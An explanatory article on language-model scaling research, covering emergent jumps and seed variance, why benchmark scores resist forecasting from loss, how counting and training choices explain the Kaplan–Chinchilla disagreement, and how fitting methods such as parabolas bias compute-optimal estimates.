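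At many sizes, the networks fell into two clusters, those that had learned a method that carried over to longer sums and those that had not, with few in between. As the networks grew, the most common result jumped from low to high at a certain size, while the share of successful runs and their average accuracy mostly rose gradually. A plot of one run per size jumps when one point comes from the failing cluster and the next from the successful one. In a similar counting experiment, some random seeds produced a sudden jump and others an almost straight line.

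Exact match could have produced the two clusters by itself. The researchers therefore also scored each sum by the highest loss on any single token of the correct answer, and averaged this over all the sums:

error = average over sums of max(loss on token 1, loss on token 2, …).

The worst token matters because one wrong digit makes the whole sum wrong. Suppose a network has a loss of 0.01 on each of 39 digits and 3 on the fortieth, where it gives the correct digit a probability of 5%. Its average loss is about 0.085, the same as that of a network with a loss of 0.085 on every digit, which gives each correct digit a probability of 92%. The average doesn't show the first network's failure, but the worst-token loss does, since it is 3 for the first network and 0.085 for the second.

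The worst-token score, a network's highest loss on any token, has no cutoff, so the thresholding objection doesn't apply to it. If two networks have nearly the same loss on every token, their scores are nearly the same too, so taking the maximum can't create a large difference between them. The clusters in the addition experiment remained under this score.

A smooth score can still bunch results together by compressing one end of the scale. Probabilities of 0.01 and 0.0001 look almost equal, but their losses are 4.6 and 9.2. If failing runs also cluster under loss, the compression of low probabilities can't be the reason. In the counting experiment, the failing runs spread out more under loss, which suggests that the accuracy scale had exaggerated their clustering.

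Part of the change is still abrupt. Single-layer networks never learned to count beyond their training length, however wide they were. In the addition task, successful runs appeared abruptly once the networks had three layers, or two attention heads (the parts that draw information from earlier tokens) per layer. Zhao and colleagues conclude that there is a minimum capacity, but that it can be well below the size at which a typical run succeeds.

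### Eighty copies of Qwen2.5

Training many large language models from scratch would cost too much, so Zhao and colleagues imitated it with the 0.5-billion-parameter version of Qwen2.5, an openly available model family. They replaced the weights in its last attention layer and its output layer with random numbers, then continued training the whole network on mixtures of news text and MMLU practice questions, using 80 seeds for each mixture.

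With 5% practice questions, most copies scored near zero on MMLU because they did not produce a valid letter. With 10%, they split into one cluster near zero and another at 25% accuracy or above. Above 20%, all of them scored around chance or better. The split at 10% also appeared in the loss on MMLU answers, where a statistical test rejected a single peak (p < 0.001). Training loss across the 80 seeds had one smooth peak, so the split was specific to the task.

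Every copy with 1.5 billion parameters and the same 10% mixture performed around chance or better. This fits a success rate that grows with size, but the larger version also went through its training data five times and the smaller one only twice. The seeds changed only the top of an already trained network, and "success" mostly meant answering with a letter. The experiment shows that runs of a real language model can split under a continuous score, but it gives little evidence of how often whole training runs split at the sizes companies use.

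In *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns*, Baherwani, Chen and colleagues (2026) studied complete training runs of small language models, with ten seeds at each of five sizes from 14 to 410 million parameters. In one task, the language model had to continue a repeated sequence of numbers. Some of the smaller ones never learned to do this, while all ten did at both 160 and 410 million parameters. The probability of the correct token stayed very low and then rose sharply between two neighbouring checkpoints. The timing of this jump varied by seed, but it came earlier on average in larger language models. When the researchers copied the later checkpoint's attention patterns into the earlier one, most of the ability appeared there too, which is strong evidence of an abrupt change inside the network. The timing of the jumps may also explain why the success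 rate rises gradually with size. If larger language models tend to learn the task sooner, more of them will have learned it by the time training stops.

Other experiments found less variation. In *PolyPythias* (2025), which also covers ten seeds at five sizes, training was stable with some exceptions. The MMLU scores of Madaan's ten runs typically differed by about half a point, but those models were still near chance, where a split would not yet be expected. *Physics of Language Models* (2025), by contrast, reports large differences in benchmark accuracy between seeds at 1.3 billion parameters, even when the training text was in the same order.

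### An average that describes no run

Averaging over seeds reduces the effect of luck in any single run, but it can hide the fact that scores fall into clusters. Suppose failing runs always score 5%, successful runs always score 90%, and only the chance of success changes with model size. The average could then be 50% at some size, even though no run scores close to 50%.

| Size | Chance of success | Average score | Most common score |
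|---|---|---|---|
| Small | 10% | 13.5% | 5% |
| Medium | 40% | 39% | 5% |
| Large | 60% | 56% | 90% |
| Very large | 90% | 81.5% | 90% |

The averages rise steadily, but no individual run scores 39% or 56%. A developer who trains one medium-sized language model and expects 39% will be wrong by at least 34 points. The most common score is one that runs actually get, but it jumps even though the chance of success rises only from 40% to 60%.

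An analyst who trains one run at each size would see a single clean jump 68% of the time, and it could occur at any of three places. In another 28% of cases, the score would fall at least once as size increased. The analyst could not see the steady change in the odds of success from either pattern. To forecast the next run, the analyst needs to know the chance of success and the score of a successful run separately.

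Averaging across runs can also create an apparent decline. In the counting experiment, average accuracy first fell and then rose as the networks got wider. Accuracy among successful runs improved throughout, and the dip came entirely from a temporary fall in the share of runs that succeeded.

### Why benchmark scores are hard to predict from loss

Scores on multiple-choice benchmarks are hard to forecast, even though forecasting them should be simple if loss falls predictably and ability tracks loss. In *Why Has Predicting Downstream Capabilities of Frontier AI Models with Scale Remained Elusive?*, Schaeffer, Schoelkopf and colleagues (2024) followed individual questions from twelve benchmarks across five language model families to find the step at which the scores stop being predictable.

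Scoring a multiple-choice question starts with the log-probability of the correct answer among everything the language model could write. The analyst converts this to a probability, divides it by the total probability of the listed options, and then marks the answer right or wrong. On ARC Challenge, a science test, the log-probability had a correlation above 0.75 with training computation for about 90% of questions. After the division, only about 40% of questions had a correlation that high. Marking answers right or wrong weakened the correlation further.

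The division causes the problem because it makes the score depend on the probabilities of the wrong options. If a language model gives the correct one of four options a probability of 0.4 and spreads the rest evenly, each wrong option has 0.2 and the answer counts as correct. If the remaining 0.6 all goes to one wrong option, the answer counts as wrong. If the correct option's probability rises from 0.1 to 0.2 to 0.4 as language models grow, while the strongest wrong option's goes from 0.05 to 0.3 and stays there, the scores are one, zero and one. These shifts don't cancel out over many questions, because whether a shift changes the score depends on how close the strongest wrong option's probability is to the correct option's.

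The Brier score didn't restore the lost correlation, because it also depends on the wrong options. Du and colleagues make a related point about studies that track only the probability of the correct answer. Wrong answers often become more probable at the same time, so a smooth rise in the correct answer's probability doesn't necessarily mean that the language model is getting better at telling them apart. That probability is easy to forecast, but a multiple-choice test measures whether the model can distinguish the correct answer from the wrong ones.

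### Do benchmark scores follow scaling laws at all?

Lourie and colleagues re-examined 46 tasks from an earlier study that related benchmark scores to loss. Scores improved smoothly and predictably on only 18 of them (39%). On the rest, scores jumped, fell, reversed direction, fluctuated widely or showed no trend.

Some of this irregularity came from how the experiments were set up. Performance on CommonsenseQA rose and fell in one study but followed a clean curve in another, which differed in the number of answer choices and in other ways. Performance on BoolQ, a test of yes-or-no questions, showed no trend across a set of language models whose losses were too close together, but showed a clearer trend over a wider range of losses. The 39% therefore describes one collection of experiments and may not hold for others.

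*Revisiting the Scaling Properties of Downstream Metrics in Large Language Model Training* (2025) reports a more optimistic result. If developers keep the ratio of training tokens to parameters fixed, it finds, the logarithm of accuracy follows a simple power law in training computation. The independent-error formula for exact match implies the same kind of curve, since the logarithm of p^L is L times the logarithm of p. Fixing the ratio removes one source of the scatter that Lourie and colleagues describe, but it limits the forecast to language models trained at that ratio.

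A forecast from benchmark scores still needs a trend to start from, and a row of zeros has none. van Adrichem, Bailey and colleagues (2026), in *Hinted Scaling Laws*, create one by making the test easier in small steps. They might show a language model the first tenth of a worked solution, then the first two tenths, or hide a varying share of its words. Even language models that fail the original test then score above zero, and accuracy rises smoothly with the amount of help. In its simplest form their formula is

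accuracy = σ(aC + bH + c),

where C is the logarithm of training computation, H the amount of help, and σ the logistic curve. The full version adds a floor and a ceiling. Fitting it yields an exchange rate between help and computation, and setting H to zero gives a forecast for the original test.

On GSM8K, a forecast based on language models trained with at most a thousandth of the target model's computation came within 3 points of the target's accuracy of 25.9%. The researchers helped these models by blending in the predictions of a stronger language model. An ordinary fit to the unaided scores missed by 13 points. Across several model families and three benchmarks, using the aided scores reduced the median error from 21 points to 4.3. All the targets were already trained, and the formula assumes a constant exchange rate, which holds better for some families than for others. Even so, an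 analyst with such a fit can predict a sharp rise while the unaided scores are still near zero.

### Which jumps survived

The retests cover only some of the published jumps, and "survived" means something different in each row below.

| Reported jump | What researchers changed | Result |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 arithmetic | Edit distance in place of exact match | Disappeared |
| Multiple-choice tasks with LaMDA | Brier score in place of accuracy | Disappeared, though Du and colleagues dispute the reading |
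| MMLU | Probability and Brier scores | Remained, but faded with fine-tuning |
| C-Eval | Probability and Brier scores | Remained |
| CommonsenseQA | Probability score | Remained |
| GSM8K | Loss as the horizontal axis | Remained under exact match |
| Three BIG-Bench tasks from the 2022 list | Loss as the horizontal axis | Remained |

Du and colleagues left out a fourth BIG-Bench task, on figures of speech, because its test set was too small to give a stable curve. They did not report gradual scores for the other three, so we know that those jumps remain after a change of axis, but not whether they would remain after a change of metric.

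Neither they nor the 2023 team rescored Word in Context. A retest would need the probabilities that each size of PaLM gave to the two possible answers, and the 2023 team had no access to PaLM, Gopher or Chinchilla.

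## Why two scaling studies disagreed about the best model size

Loss falls much more smoothly than benchmark scores rise, so developers plan large training runs with scaling laws fitted to the losses of smaller ones. The main use of such a law is to decide how to spend a fixed budget of computation. Training a language model with N parameters on D tokens takes about

C = 6ND

arithmetic operations. Each parameter takes part in one multiplication and one addition per token when the language model makes a prediction, and working out how to adjust the parameters afterwards costs about twice as much again. With C fixed, a developer who doubles N has to halve D. The compute-optimal split is the one that gives the lowest loss.

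Two teams estimated how the best model size N grows with the compute budget C and got different answers. Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues at OpenAI found in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (2020) that the best N grows as C^0.73, which leaves C^0.27 for the number of training tokens. Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues at DeepMind found in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (2022) that N and the number of tokens should both grow as about C^0.50. The table shows what each result implies for a budget 1,000 times larger.

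| Study | Parameters | Tokens | Tokens per parameter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kaplan and colleagues | 155 times more | 6.5 times more | 24 times fewer |
| Hoffmann and colleagues | 32 times more | 32 times more | Unchanged |

Kaplan and colleagues concluded that "big models may be more important than big data", and developers followed that conclusion. GPT-3 had 175 billion parameters and Gopher had 280 billion, but both were trained on about 300 billion tokens. Hoffmann and colleagues then used roughly as much compute as Gopher had taken to train Chinchilla, a language model with 70 billion parameters, on 1.4 trillion tokens. Chinchilla scored 67.6% on the MMLU exam questions, compared with Gopher's 60.0%. Hoffmann and colleagues also trained two language models with 10^21 operations each. One had 2.8 billion parameters, close to the best size under their own scaling law, and the other had 4.7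 billion, close to the best size under Kaplan's. The smaller model ended with the lower loss.

These comparisons are good evidence that Kaplan's law overestimated the best size for language models, but they don't explain why. Hoffmann and colleagues suspected the learning rate, which sets how far each training update moves the parameters. Developers usually lower it gradually during training, which is called decay. Kaplan's team had planned the decay for about 130 billion tokens in every run, so a loss recorded much earlier was higher than it would have been if the decay had been planned for a shorter run. Two studies in 2024 tested this explanation and found other causes.

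### A block of parameters left out of the count

A language model stores a list of numbers, called an embedding, for every token in its vocabulary. The number of embedding parameters is the vocabulary size times the network's width. In one of Kaplan's smallest networks, with two layers and a width of 128, the embeddings had about 6.4 million parameters and the rest of the network had about 0.4 million. In a network with 1.5 billion other parameters, the embeddings added only about 5%.

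Kaplan and colleagues left the embeddings out of both the parameter count (N) and the training compute (C) because networks of different depths then fell on a single curve of loss against size. In *Reconciling Kaplan and Chinchilla Scaling Laws*, Pearce and Song (2024) trace most of the disagreement to this choice, combined with the small size of Kaplan's networks.

To see how leaving out a block of parameters bends a power law, suppose the block always has 10 million and the best ratio is always 20 tokens per parameter, counting all parameters. The true exponent is then 0.50, but an analyst who ignores the block would record the following values.

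| Counted parameters | All parameters | Tokens | Counted computation | Exponent since previous row |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 million | 11 million | 220 million | 1.3 × 10^15 | – |
| 10 million | 20 million | 400 million | 2.4 × 10^16 | 0.79 |
| 100 million | 110 million | 2.2 billion | 1.3 × 10^18 | 0.57 |
| 1 billion | 1.01 billion | 20.2 billion | 1.2 × 10^20 | 0.51 |

From the first row to the second, the counted size grows tenfold, while the full size and the number of tokens each less than double. Counted computation therefore grows only 18-fold, which gives an exponent of 0.79 for counted size against counted computation. The exponent approaches 0.50 as the block becomes negligible.

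The omission also changes which network looks best. When the networks in the first and third rows have the same counted computation, the first actually uses 11 times that amount and the third uses 1.1 times. This gives small networks an unfair advantage, which lowers the apparent best size at small budgets and makes the line even steeper.

An error changes the slope of the fitted line only if its relative size changes with scale. If an analyst overestimated the size of every network by 15%, the line would shift but keep its slope. *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling* (2025) found three possible readings of Chinchilla's published parameter counts, which differ by up to 15.2%, and choosing among them made no meaningful difference to the fitted law. Additive or systematic errors distorted the law most.

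Real embedding blocks do grow, because larger networks are wider. Pearce and Song approximate the total as

N_total = N + 47,491 × N^(1/3),

where N leaves out the embeddings. The two parts are equal at about 10 million parameters each. Combining this with a loss formula fitted to Chinchilla's training runs, they derived the exponent that an analyst would see at each size. It is about 0.85 at 10 million counted parameters, 0.61 at 100 million and 0.54 at a billion. They then simulated training runs over Kaplan's range of sizes, from under a thousand parameters to 1.5 billion, and fitted a single power law. The exponent came out at 0.74 or 0.78, depending on which published constants they used in the loss formula.

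The simulation assumes that the formula holds for networks tens of thousands of times smaller than any that Hoffmann's team trained. Pearce and Song therefore also trained five networks, ranging from 0.8 to 4.6 million total parameters. They got an exponent of 0.49 when they counted every parameter and 0.74 when they left out the embeddings. Both exponents come from the same training runs, so the difference is due only to the counting rule. However, the largest network was less than six times the size of the smallest, and the networks processed only 16 tokens at a time.

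### Nine hundred runs, one correction at a time

In *Resolving Discrepancies in Compute-Optimal Scaling of Language Models*, Porian, Wortsman and colleagues (2024) studied the disagreement by retraining models. They started with Kaplan's main settings and corrected them step by step. They analyzed more than 900 runs, using models with 5 to 901 million parameters and two collections of web text.

Kaplan and colleagues got an exponent of 0.88 directly from their runs, then lowered it to 0.73 with a calculated adjustment for batch size, the number of tokens a network processes between updates. Porian and colleagues started by imitating the unadjusted analysis and got an exponent close to 0.88.

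| Settings | Exponent, OpenWebText2 | Exponent, RefinedWeb | Growth in best N for 1,000 times the budget (RefinedWeb) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imitation of Kaplan's | 0.864 | 0.835 | 320-fold |
| Last layer counted | 0.699 | 0.706 | 131-fold |
| Warmup also shortened | 0.603 | 0.602 | 64-fold |
| Decay also fitted to each run | 0.574 | 0.571 | 52-fold |
| Optimizer tuned, no decay | 0.518 | 0.497 | 31-fold |

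The first correction is close to Pearce and Song's. A language model's last layer multiplies its internal state by a matrix to produce a score for every token in the vocabulary. This matrix is as large as the embedding table, and in many networks, including Kaplan's, the two are the same matrix. Looking up an embedding takes almost no computation, but the last layer's multiplication takes a lot. Leaving the last layer out of the count removed 93.5% of the parameters that Porian and colleagues counted in their smallest network and 8.4% in their largest.

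The next correction concerns warmup, the start of training, when the learning rate climbs from near zero. Kaplan's team used 3,000 warmup updates for every network, or about 1.57 billion tokens. At 20 tokens per parameter, a network with 5 million parameters should train on only 100 million tokens, less than a fifteenth of that. Small networks therefore had to train for longer than was otherwise best to get through the warmup. This inflated the best number of tokens at small budgets, so that number seemed to grow slowly with the budget and the best model size seemed to grow fast. Porian and colleagues set the warmup to one token per parameter, and the exponent fell to 0.60.

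They then tested Hoffmann's explanation by setting the learning-rate decay schedule separately for each network and budget. The exponent only fell to 0.57, which left most of the remaining gap unexplained. In the final experiment, they removed decay, tuned other settings and matched Hoffmann's result. Decay substantially lowered the loss at larger budgets, but it has little effect on the best split between parameters and tokens.

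The final correction was to tune the optimizer, the algorithm that updates the parameters. With Kaplan's batch of 524,288 tokens, a network training on 100 million tokens gets fewer than 200 updates. Porian and colleagues chose a batch size and learning rate for each network size, along with a setting that controls how heavily the optimizer averages over past updates. Their smallest network used batches of about 41,000 tokens. The resulting law predicts a best size within 15% of Chinchilla's when extrapolated more than 20,000-fold to Chinchilla's budget.

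The team tuned these settings using runs at 20 tokens per parameter, roughly Chinchilla's own ratio, which could have favoured Chinchilla's result. When they estimated the effect of ideal tuning at every ratio, the exponent moved by less than 0.032, away from Kaplan's value.

None of these problems showed in the quality of the fit. On RefinedWeb, the imitation of Kaplan's analysis had an R² of 0.999, meaning that the points lay almost exactly on a straight line, and a 95% interval of 0.82 to 0.85. The final, corrected fit had a slightly lower R² of 0.997. A plot of the lowest loss at each budget would not have revealed the problems either, because poor training made the losses too high, the missing last layer made the computation look too low, and the two errors nearly cancelled.

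### How much did the counting matter?

Both teams found that counting was the largest single cause and that decay mattered little. In Pearce and Song's experiments, the exponent was 0.49 both for networks trained without decay and for networks trained six times each with decay planned for different lengths. The teams disagree about how much of the difference counting alone explains. Pearce and Song found that it accounts for the whole drop from 0.74 to 0.49, while Porian and colleagues found that it lowers the exponent by 0.13 to 0.17, leaving it at 0.70.

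Part of the difference comes from where the two teams started. Pearce and Song set out to explain 0.73, which already included Kaplan's batch-size adjustment, and they had chosen a good learning rate for each network. Porian and colleagues got 0.717 when they kept their tuned settings but restored the long warmup and again left the last layer out of the count. Tuning therefore accounts for most of the distance between 0.88 and 0.73. The actual dispute is over the rest, which Porian and colleagues divide between counting and warmup.

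Model size probably explains some of that too. Pearce and Song trained networks so small that the omitted block was larger than the rest of the network, and the counting rule matters most at that size. Porian's experiments used about a thousand times more computation, close to Kaplan's budgets. Kaplan's published plot also supports the warmup explanation, since at many budgets the best number of updates was below or near the 3,000 that warmup took. Porian's account therefore better explains what happened in Kaplan's runs, while Pearce and Song show more clearly that a counting rule can produce such an exponent by itself. Porian and colleagues released their data, so another analyst could recount the tuned runs without the last layer and measure directly how much of the disagreement that omission explains.

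Each share could also depend on the order of the corrections. On RefinedWeb, tuning lowered the exponent by about 0.12 when the other problems were still present and by about 0.11 when it came last, so the order made little difference in this case.

### What refitting can repair

An analyst can correct the counting rule with only each network's width and the vocabulary size, then refit the same losses against the new totals. The warmup, batch size and learning rate, however, affected the losses themselves. A small network that spent most of its training in warmup has a high loss, and that loss is a correct measurement of a badly trained network. An analyst can't work out what good training would have achieved by fitting a different equation to it, or by using a bootstrap, because every resample draws on the same badly trained networks.

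Kaplan's batch-size adjustment comes closest to an exception. The team ran separate experiments on how batch size affects the number of updates a network needs, and used the results to estimate how much computation each run would have taken with small batches. The resulting 0.73 seems to have been a good estimate, since Porian got 0.717 from retrained networks. But the team had to know about the problem before they could adjust for it, and they needed new training runs as well as a new formula. They also warned in an appendix that short runs might benefit from higher learning rates, which they hadn't tried.

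Outsiders can't redo the counts for Kaplan's original runs because, according to *Practical Scaling Laws* (2026), the raw data are not public. That paper uses some of Porian's runs instead. Authors can avoid this problem by reporting several counts. *Compute-Optimal Scaling Laws for Spiking Language Models* (2026), a study of networks whose units communicate in pulses, for example, gives its exponent under three counting rules.

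The three problems Porian and colleagues identified all shrink as networks grow. In a large enough network, the last layer is a negligible share of the total, a warmup of 3,000 updates is a short part of training, and the optimizer settings matter less. Kaplan's law was wrong at large scale because its slope came from small runs, where these problems were largest.

Hoffmann and colleagues agree with the 2020 study that loss follows a predictable trend and that compute-optimal training stops well before the loss reaches its minimum. It is less certain that parameters and tokens should grow at exactly the same rate. In *Skaling*, Videau, Youbi-Idrissi and colleagues (2026) estimated the best ratio of tokens to parameters on two large sets of training runs. The ratio falls as the budget grows in one set, called Farseer, which corresponds to an exponent for N of about 0.57. It rises in the other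 set, where their fitted formula implies an exponent of about 0.46. *Neural Scaling Universality* (2026) reports 0.50 for the same Farseer data. For a budget 1,000 times larger, these exponents imply 24 to 51 times as many parameters, well below Kaplan's 155.

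## How the fitting method changes a scaling law drawn from the same training runs

Differences in training explain much of the disagreement between Kaplan's scaling law and Hoffmann's, but analysts can also get different scaling laws from the same training runs. Hoffmann and colleagues trained more than 400 language models and used three methods to estimate the best split between parameters and tokens. Two methods gave similar answers, but the third implied a much smaller model for the same amount of compute. Another team explained the discrepancy two years later.

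### A loss in three parts

Hoffmann's team described the final loss of a training run with the formula

L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β,

where N is the number of parameters and D the number of training tokens. E is the loss that even a perfect predictor would have, because the next word of a text is never certain. A/N^α is the extra loss from having only N parameters, even with perfect training. B/D^β is the extra loss from training for a limited number of steps on a limited sample of text. The analyst estimates five constants from the data: E, A, B and the exponents α and β, which set how fast the two extra losses shrink. With α at 0.34, for example, doubling the number of parameters cuts the second term by 21%.

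The best split follows from this formula. Since C = 6ND, a developer with a fixed budget who raises N by 1% must cut D by 1%. The larger N lowers the second term by about α%, and the smaller D raises the third by about β%. At the best split the two changes cancel, so

αA/N^α = βB/D^β.

Replacing D with C/(6N) and solving for N gives

N = G × (C/6)^(β/(α+β)), with G = (αA/βB)^(1/(α+β)).

The best size therefore grows as C^(β/(α+β)). If β is larger than α, the loss from limited data shrinks faster than the loss from limited parameters, and a developer with a growing budget should put more of the increase into parameters. If the two are equal, the exponent is 0.5 and the best ratio of tokens to parameters is the same at every budget. The exponent depends only on α and β, but the ratio also depends on A and B, so two fits with the same exponent can give quite different best sizes at the same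 budget.

### Three estimates from overlapping runs

In the lowest-loss method, the team trained each size of language model four times, planning the learning-rate decay for a different training length each time, and tracked the loss throughout. For each of 1,500 compute budgets, they found the run with the lowest loss, then fitted a power law to the sizes of the models in those runs.

For the parabola method, the team fixed nine compute budgets between 6 × 10^18 and 3 × 10^21 operations and trained models of different sizes at each. At each budget, the final losses formed a U-shaped curve when plotted against the logarithm of model size. The team fitted a parabola to each curve, took the parabola's lowest point as the best size for that budget, and fitted a power law to the nine best sizes.

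The formula fit used the final losses from both experiments. A program called an optimizer adjusted the formula's five constants step by step, searching for the values that best matched those losses.

| Method | Exponent for N | 80% bootstrap interval | Growth in best N for 1,000 times the budget |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lowest loss | 0.50 | 0.488–0.502 | 32-fold |
| Parabolas | 0.49 | 0.462–0.534 | 30-fold |
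| Formula fit | 0.46 | 0.454–0.455 | 24-fold |

At Gopher's compute budget of 5.76 × 10^23 operations, the lowest-loss method gave a best model size of 67 billion parameters, and the formula fit gave 40 billion. The team built Chinchilla with 70 billion.

Hoffmann and colleagues had a reasonable explanation for the lower figure, though most of the discrepancy had another cause. In their data, the best size appeared to grow more slowly at high budgets, and their error measure, the Huber loss, gave those budgets more weight. The Huber loss squares small errors but counts large ones only in proportion to their size, so that a few odd runs cannot dominate the fit. The low-budget runs fitted worse and therefore had less influence.

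### An optimizer that stopped too soon

Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024), in *Chinchilla Scaling*, recovered 245 of the runs from a figure in the 2022 paper. The figure showed each run as a coloured dot, whose position gave the size and computation and whose colour gave the loss to within about 0.01. The team excluded five runs with unusually high losses, all with fewer than 0.4 tokens per parameter, and refitted the same formula to the remaining 240.

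| Constant | Hoffmann's fit | Refit | Standard error of the refit |
|---|---|---|---|
| E | 1.69 | 1.82 | 0.03 |
| A | 406 | 482 | 125 |
| B | 411 | 2,085 | 1,293 |
| α | 0.339 | 0.348 | 0.02 |
| β | 0.285 | 0.366 | 0.02 |

When refitted, the same formula gives an exponent of 0.51 for the best model size, in line with the lowest-loss and parabola methods. The recommended ratio falls from around 70 tokens per parameter to around 20, the ratio used for Chinchilla.

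Hoffmann's team averaged the errors over the runs instead of adding them up. The best constants are the same either way, but averaging over 400 runs makes every improvement 400 times smaller. An optimizer stops when the next step would bring almost no improvement, so this one stopped before it reached the best values. One of the paper's lead authors confirmed the mistake.

The early stop also explains the very narrow published interval. In the bootstrap, each fit ended close to its starting point, so the results were similar regardless of the resampled data. The 80% interval from the refit is about 50 times wider than the published one. Since uncertainty shrinks with the square root of the number of runs, matching the published interval would take about 600,000 runs, 2,500 times the 240 used. A bootstrap measures how the estimate varies between resamples only if the optimizer converges on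 each one.

The paper also rounded β to 0.28 from the 0.2849 in its source files. For a run of 10^11 tokens, this raises the data term by 13%, because 10^11 to the power 0.0049 is 1.13. Rounding accounted for most of the misfit between the printed formula and the recovered runs, but the unrounded constants still fitted significantly worse than the new ones.

Other researchers had already used the faulty constants. In a summary for Epoch AI, the research group that carried out the refit, Besiroglu and colleagues list studies of how small a language model should be if many people will use it, a widely read essay on running out of training text, and some of Epoch's own forecasts. The correction did not change the advice to use about 20 tokens per parameter, because that advice did not depend on the formula fit.

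### Errors in the recovered data

The refit also contained an error, which Derek Jones reported in Shape of Code's *Chinchilla Scaling* (2024). He extracted the plotted points directly from the original PDF. His values for computation agreed to five decimal places with those Besiroglu's team had recovered, but his values for model size did not. The team had used the height of the printed text to estimate the positions of some size labels on the vertical axis, and the resulting distances were inconsistent with a logarithmic scale.

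With corrected positions and a bootstrapped fit, Jones got 370 for A instead of 482 and 0.33 for α instead of 0.35, while β stayed at 0.37. These changes are no larger than the standard errors, and they move the exponent for the best model size only from 0.51 to about 0.53. Correcting the extraction error does not reproduce the 2022 values.

The optimizer's starting point can change the fitted scaling law. Li and colleagues fitted the recovered data with the optimizer starting at Hoffmann's published constants. It ended at almost the same constants, even though a search from 4,500 starting points found a better match. An analyst who reasonably used the published values as a first guess would have seemed to confirm them.

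### Why a parabola misses the lowest point

The parabola method can give wrong results even when the data contain no noise. In *Problems with Chinchilla Approach 2*, Czech, Xu and colleagues (2026) fitted parabolas to losses calculated directly from the Chinchilla formula, and the results were wrong whenever α and β differed. Developers including Meta and DeepSeek have used the method, which looks safer because it needs only simple least-squares fits and no elaborate search.

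The reason is the shape of the valley. Let N* be the true best size at some budget and let x = ln(N/N*), so that x is zero at the best size and about 0.69 at twice that size. At the best split, αA/N^α and βB/D^β have the same value, which we can call k. For other sizes at the same budget, the Chinchilla formula then becomes

L = E + k × (e^(−αx)/α + e^(βx)/β).

A Taylor expansion rewrites a curve near a point as a sum of powers of x. For this curve it gives

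L = constant + (k(α+β)/2) × (x² − (α−β)x³/3 + …).

The x² term is a parabola with its lowest point at zero, where it should be. The x³ term has opposite signs on either side of zero, so it makes one side of the loss curve steeper than the other. If α equals β, this term and all later odd powers vanish, and the curve is symmetric. If α is larger than β, the loss rises more slowly on the side with larger language models. Because a parabola is symmetric, the best-fitting one has its lowest point shifted toward that side.

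If the tested sizes are spread evenly from x = −w to x = w, where x is the natural log of model size divided by the best size, least squares shifts the lowest point of the fitted curve by roughly (α−β)w²/10. For α = 0.34, β = 0.28 and sizes from a sixteenth of the best to sixteen times the best, w is ln 16 = 2.77 and the shift is 0.046. The estimated best size is then about 5% too large and the token count about 5% too small. Czech's team found an error of 5.1% in the token count over this range and 0.3% with sizes from half to twice the best. When α was three times β, making the loss curve much more lopsided, the wider range gave an error of 23%.

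The budget enters the expression for L only through k, which stretches the valley vertically without changing where a fitted parabola has its lowest point. The estimate is therefore off by the same factor at every budget. If the true best sizes are 1, 10 and 100 billion, the parabolas give about 1.05, 10.5 and 105 billion. On logarithmic axes, these points lie on a line with the correct slope but a slightly high intercept. The fitted exponent is therefore correct, so the error doesn't affect a study that reports only exponents, but a developer who reads a size off the line will get one about 5% too large.

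### Testing the wrong range of sizes

These calculations assume that the tested sizes are centred on the best one, which the analyst doesn't know beforehand. If they are centred elsewhere, the parabola can misplace the best size even in a symmetric valley, because its lowest point shifts toward the tested sizes. With α and β both at 0.31 and a very narrow range centred on three times the best token count, the parabola's estimate of the best count is about 4% too high. Testing a wider range reduces this error because it covers more of the valley, but it increases the error from unequal exponents.

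If the centre of the range is off by the same factor at every budget, the exponent is again correct and only the intercept is wrong. Czech's team also simulated a centre that drifted, from the correct token count at the lowest budget to three times the best count at the highest. The errors then grew with the budget, which changed the slope of the line too. On the lopsided valley, extending the line to 10^24 operations, a thousand times the largest simulated budget, gave token counts up to 35% too high because of drift. In other cases the errors from drift and from unequal exponents partly cancelled. The published curves for Chinchilla, Llama 3 and DeepSeek all show signs of off-centre ranges, though the team judged this only by eye.

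### What the parabolas cost Llama 3

Meta used the parabola method to plan Llama 3 405B, which took 3.8 × 10^25 operations to train. Czech and colleagues recovered the data for the small training runs from Meta's published figure and fitted it with parabolas and, separately, with the Chinchilla formula. At Llama 3 405B's training budget, the estimated optimal number of tokens was about 60% higher with the parabolas than with the formula, so the optimal model was a little over a third smaller.

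To estimate the cost, they calculated the smallest budget that would reach the same loss if the developer split it as the formula recommends. That budget was 6.5% smaller than the full one, a saving of about $1.4 million, with a 90% interval from $0.4 million to $2.9 million. The waste is small compared with the 60% error because the loss changes little around its minimum.

Unequal exponents can't explain much of the error, since α and β were almost equal in the Llama 3 fit. A simulation with those exponents, a narrow range of sizes and a threefold drift produced only 0.2% waste. But the disagreement nearly disappeared when the researchers removed runs far to one side of a valley and budgets at which the losses showed no clear valley. This suggests that the placement of Meta's test runs was the main cause, and that its pattern caused more error than the simulated drift.

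Both the 60% and the 6.5% are differences between two fits. Nobody trained a second Llama 3 with the other split, and the comparison has no valid baseline if the Chinchilla formula fails at that scale. The simulations establish that parabolas are biased when the formula is true, but they can't establish how much Meta lost.

### Searching over two numbers instead of five

Fitting the formula directly avoids the parabola's bias but requires an optimizer again, and Czech's team examined why its search is hard. On noise-free data from their lopsided valley, the error was hundreds of billions of times more sensitive to changes in some directions than in others. Changing α and β affected it strongly, while changing A and B barely affected it. An optimizer can therefore find the exponents and stop with A and B still wrong, because the error has almost stopped falling. A and B help set the recommended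 ratio of tokens to parameters, so the mistake can distort that ratio even when the fit looks good.

Once α and β are fixed, the formula is linear in E, A and B. Their solution therefore uses ordinary least squares to calculate the best values of those three directly, and the optimizer searches only over α and β. A grid of 1,024 starting points covers 32 values of each exponent, whereas the same number spread over all five constants covers only four values of each. In the search over α and β, the most sensitive direction was only about eleven times as sensitive as the least.

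On 9,216 simulated data sets with noise, drifting ranges and an α three times as large as β, the worst error in the exponent for the best model size was 716% with parabolas, 44% with a careful five-parameter search like Hoffmann's and 34% with the two-parameter search. The two searches had about the same typical error. These conditions were chosen to be difficult for parabolas, but even with symmetric loss curves and perfectly centred ranges, the parabola estimates had about eight times the variance of the others. All the data sets were generated from the Chinchilla formula, so the comparison shows which method best recovers the formula's constants, not whether real losses follow it.

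### One set of runs, five recommended sizes

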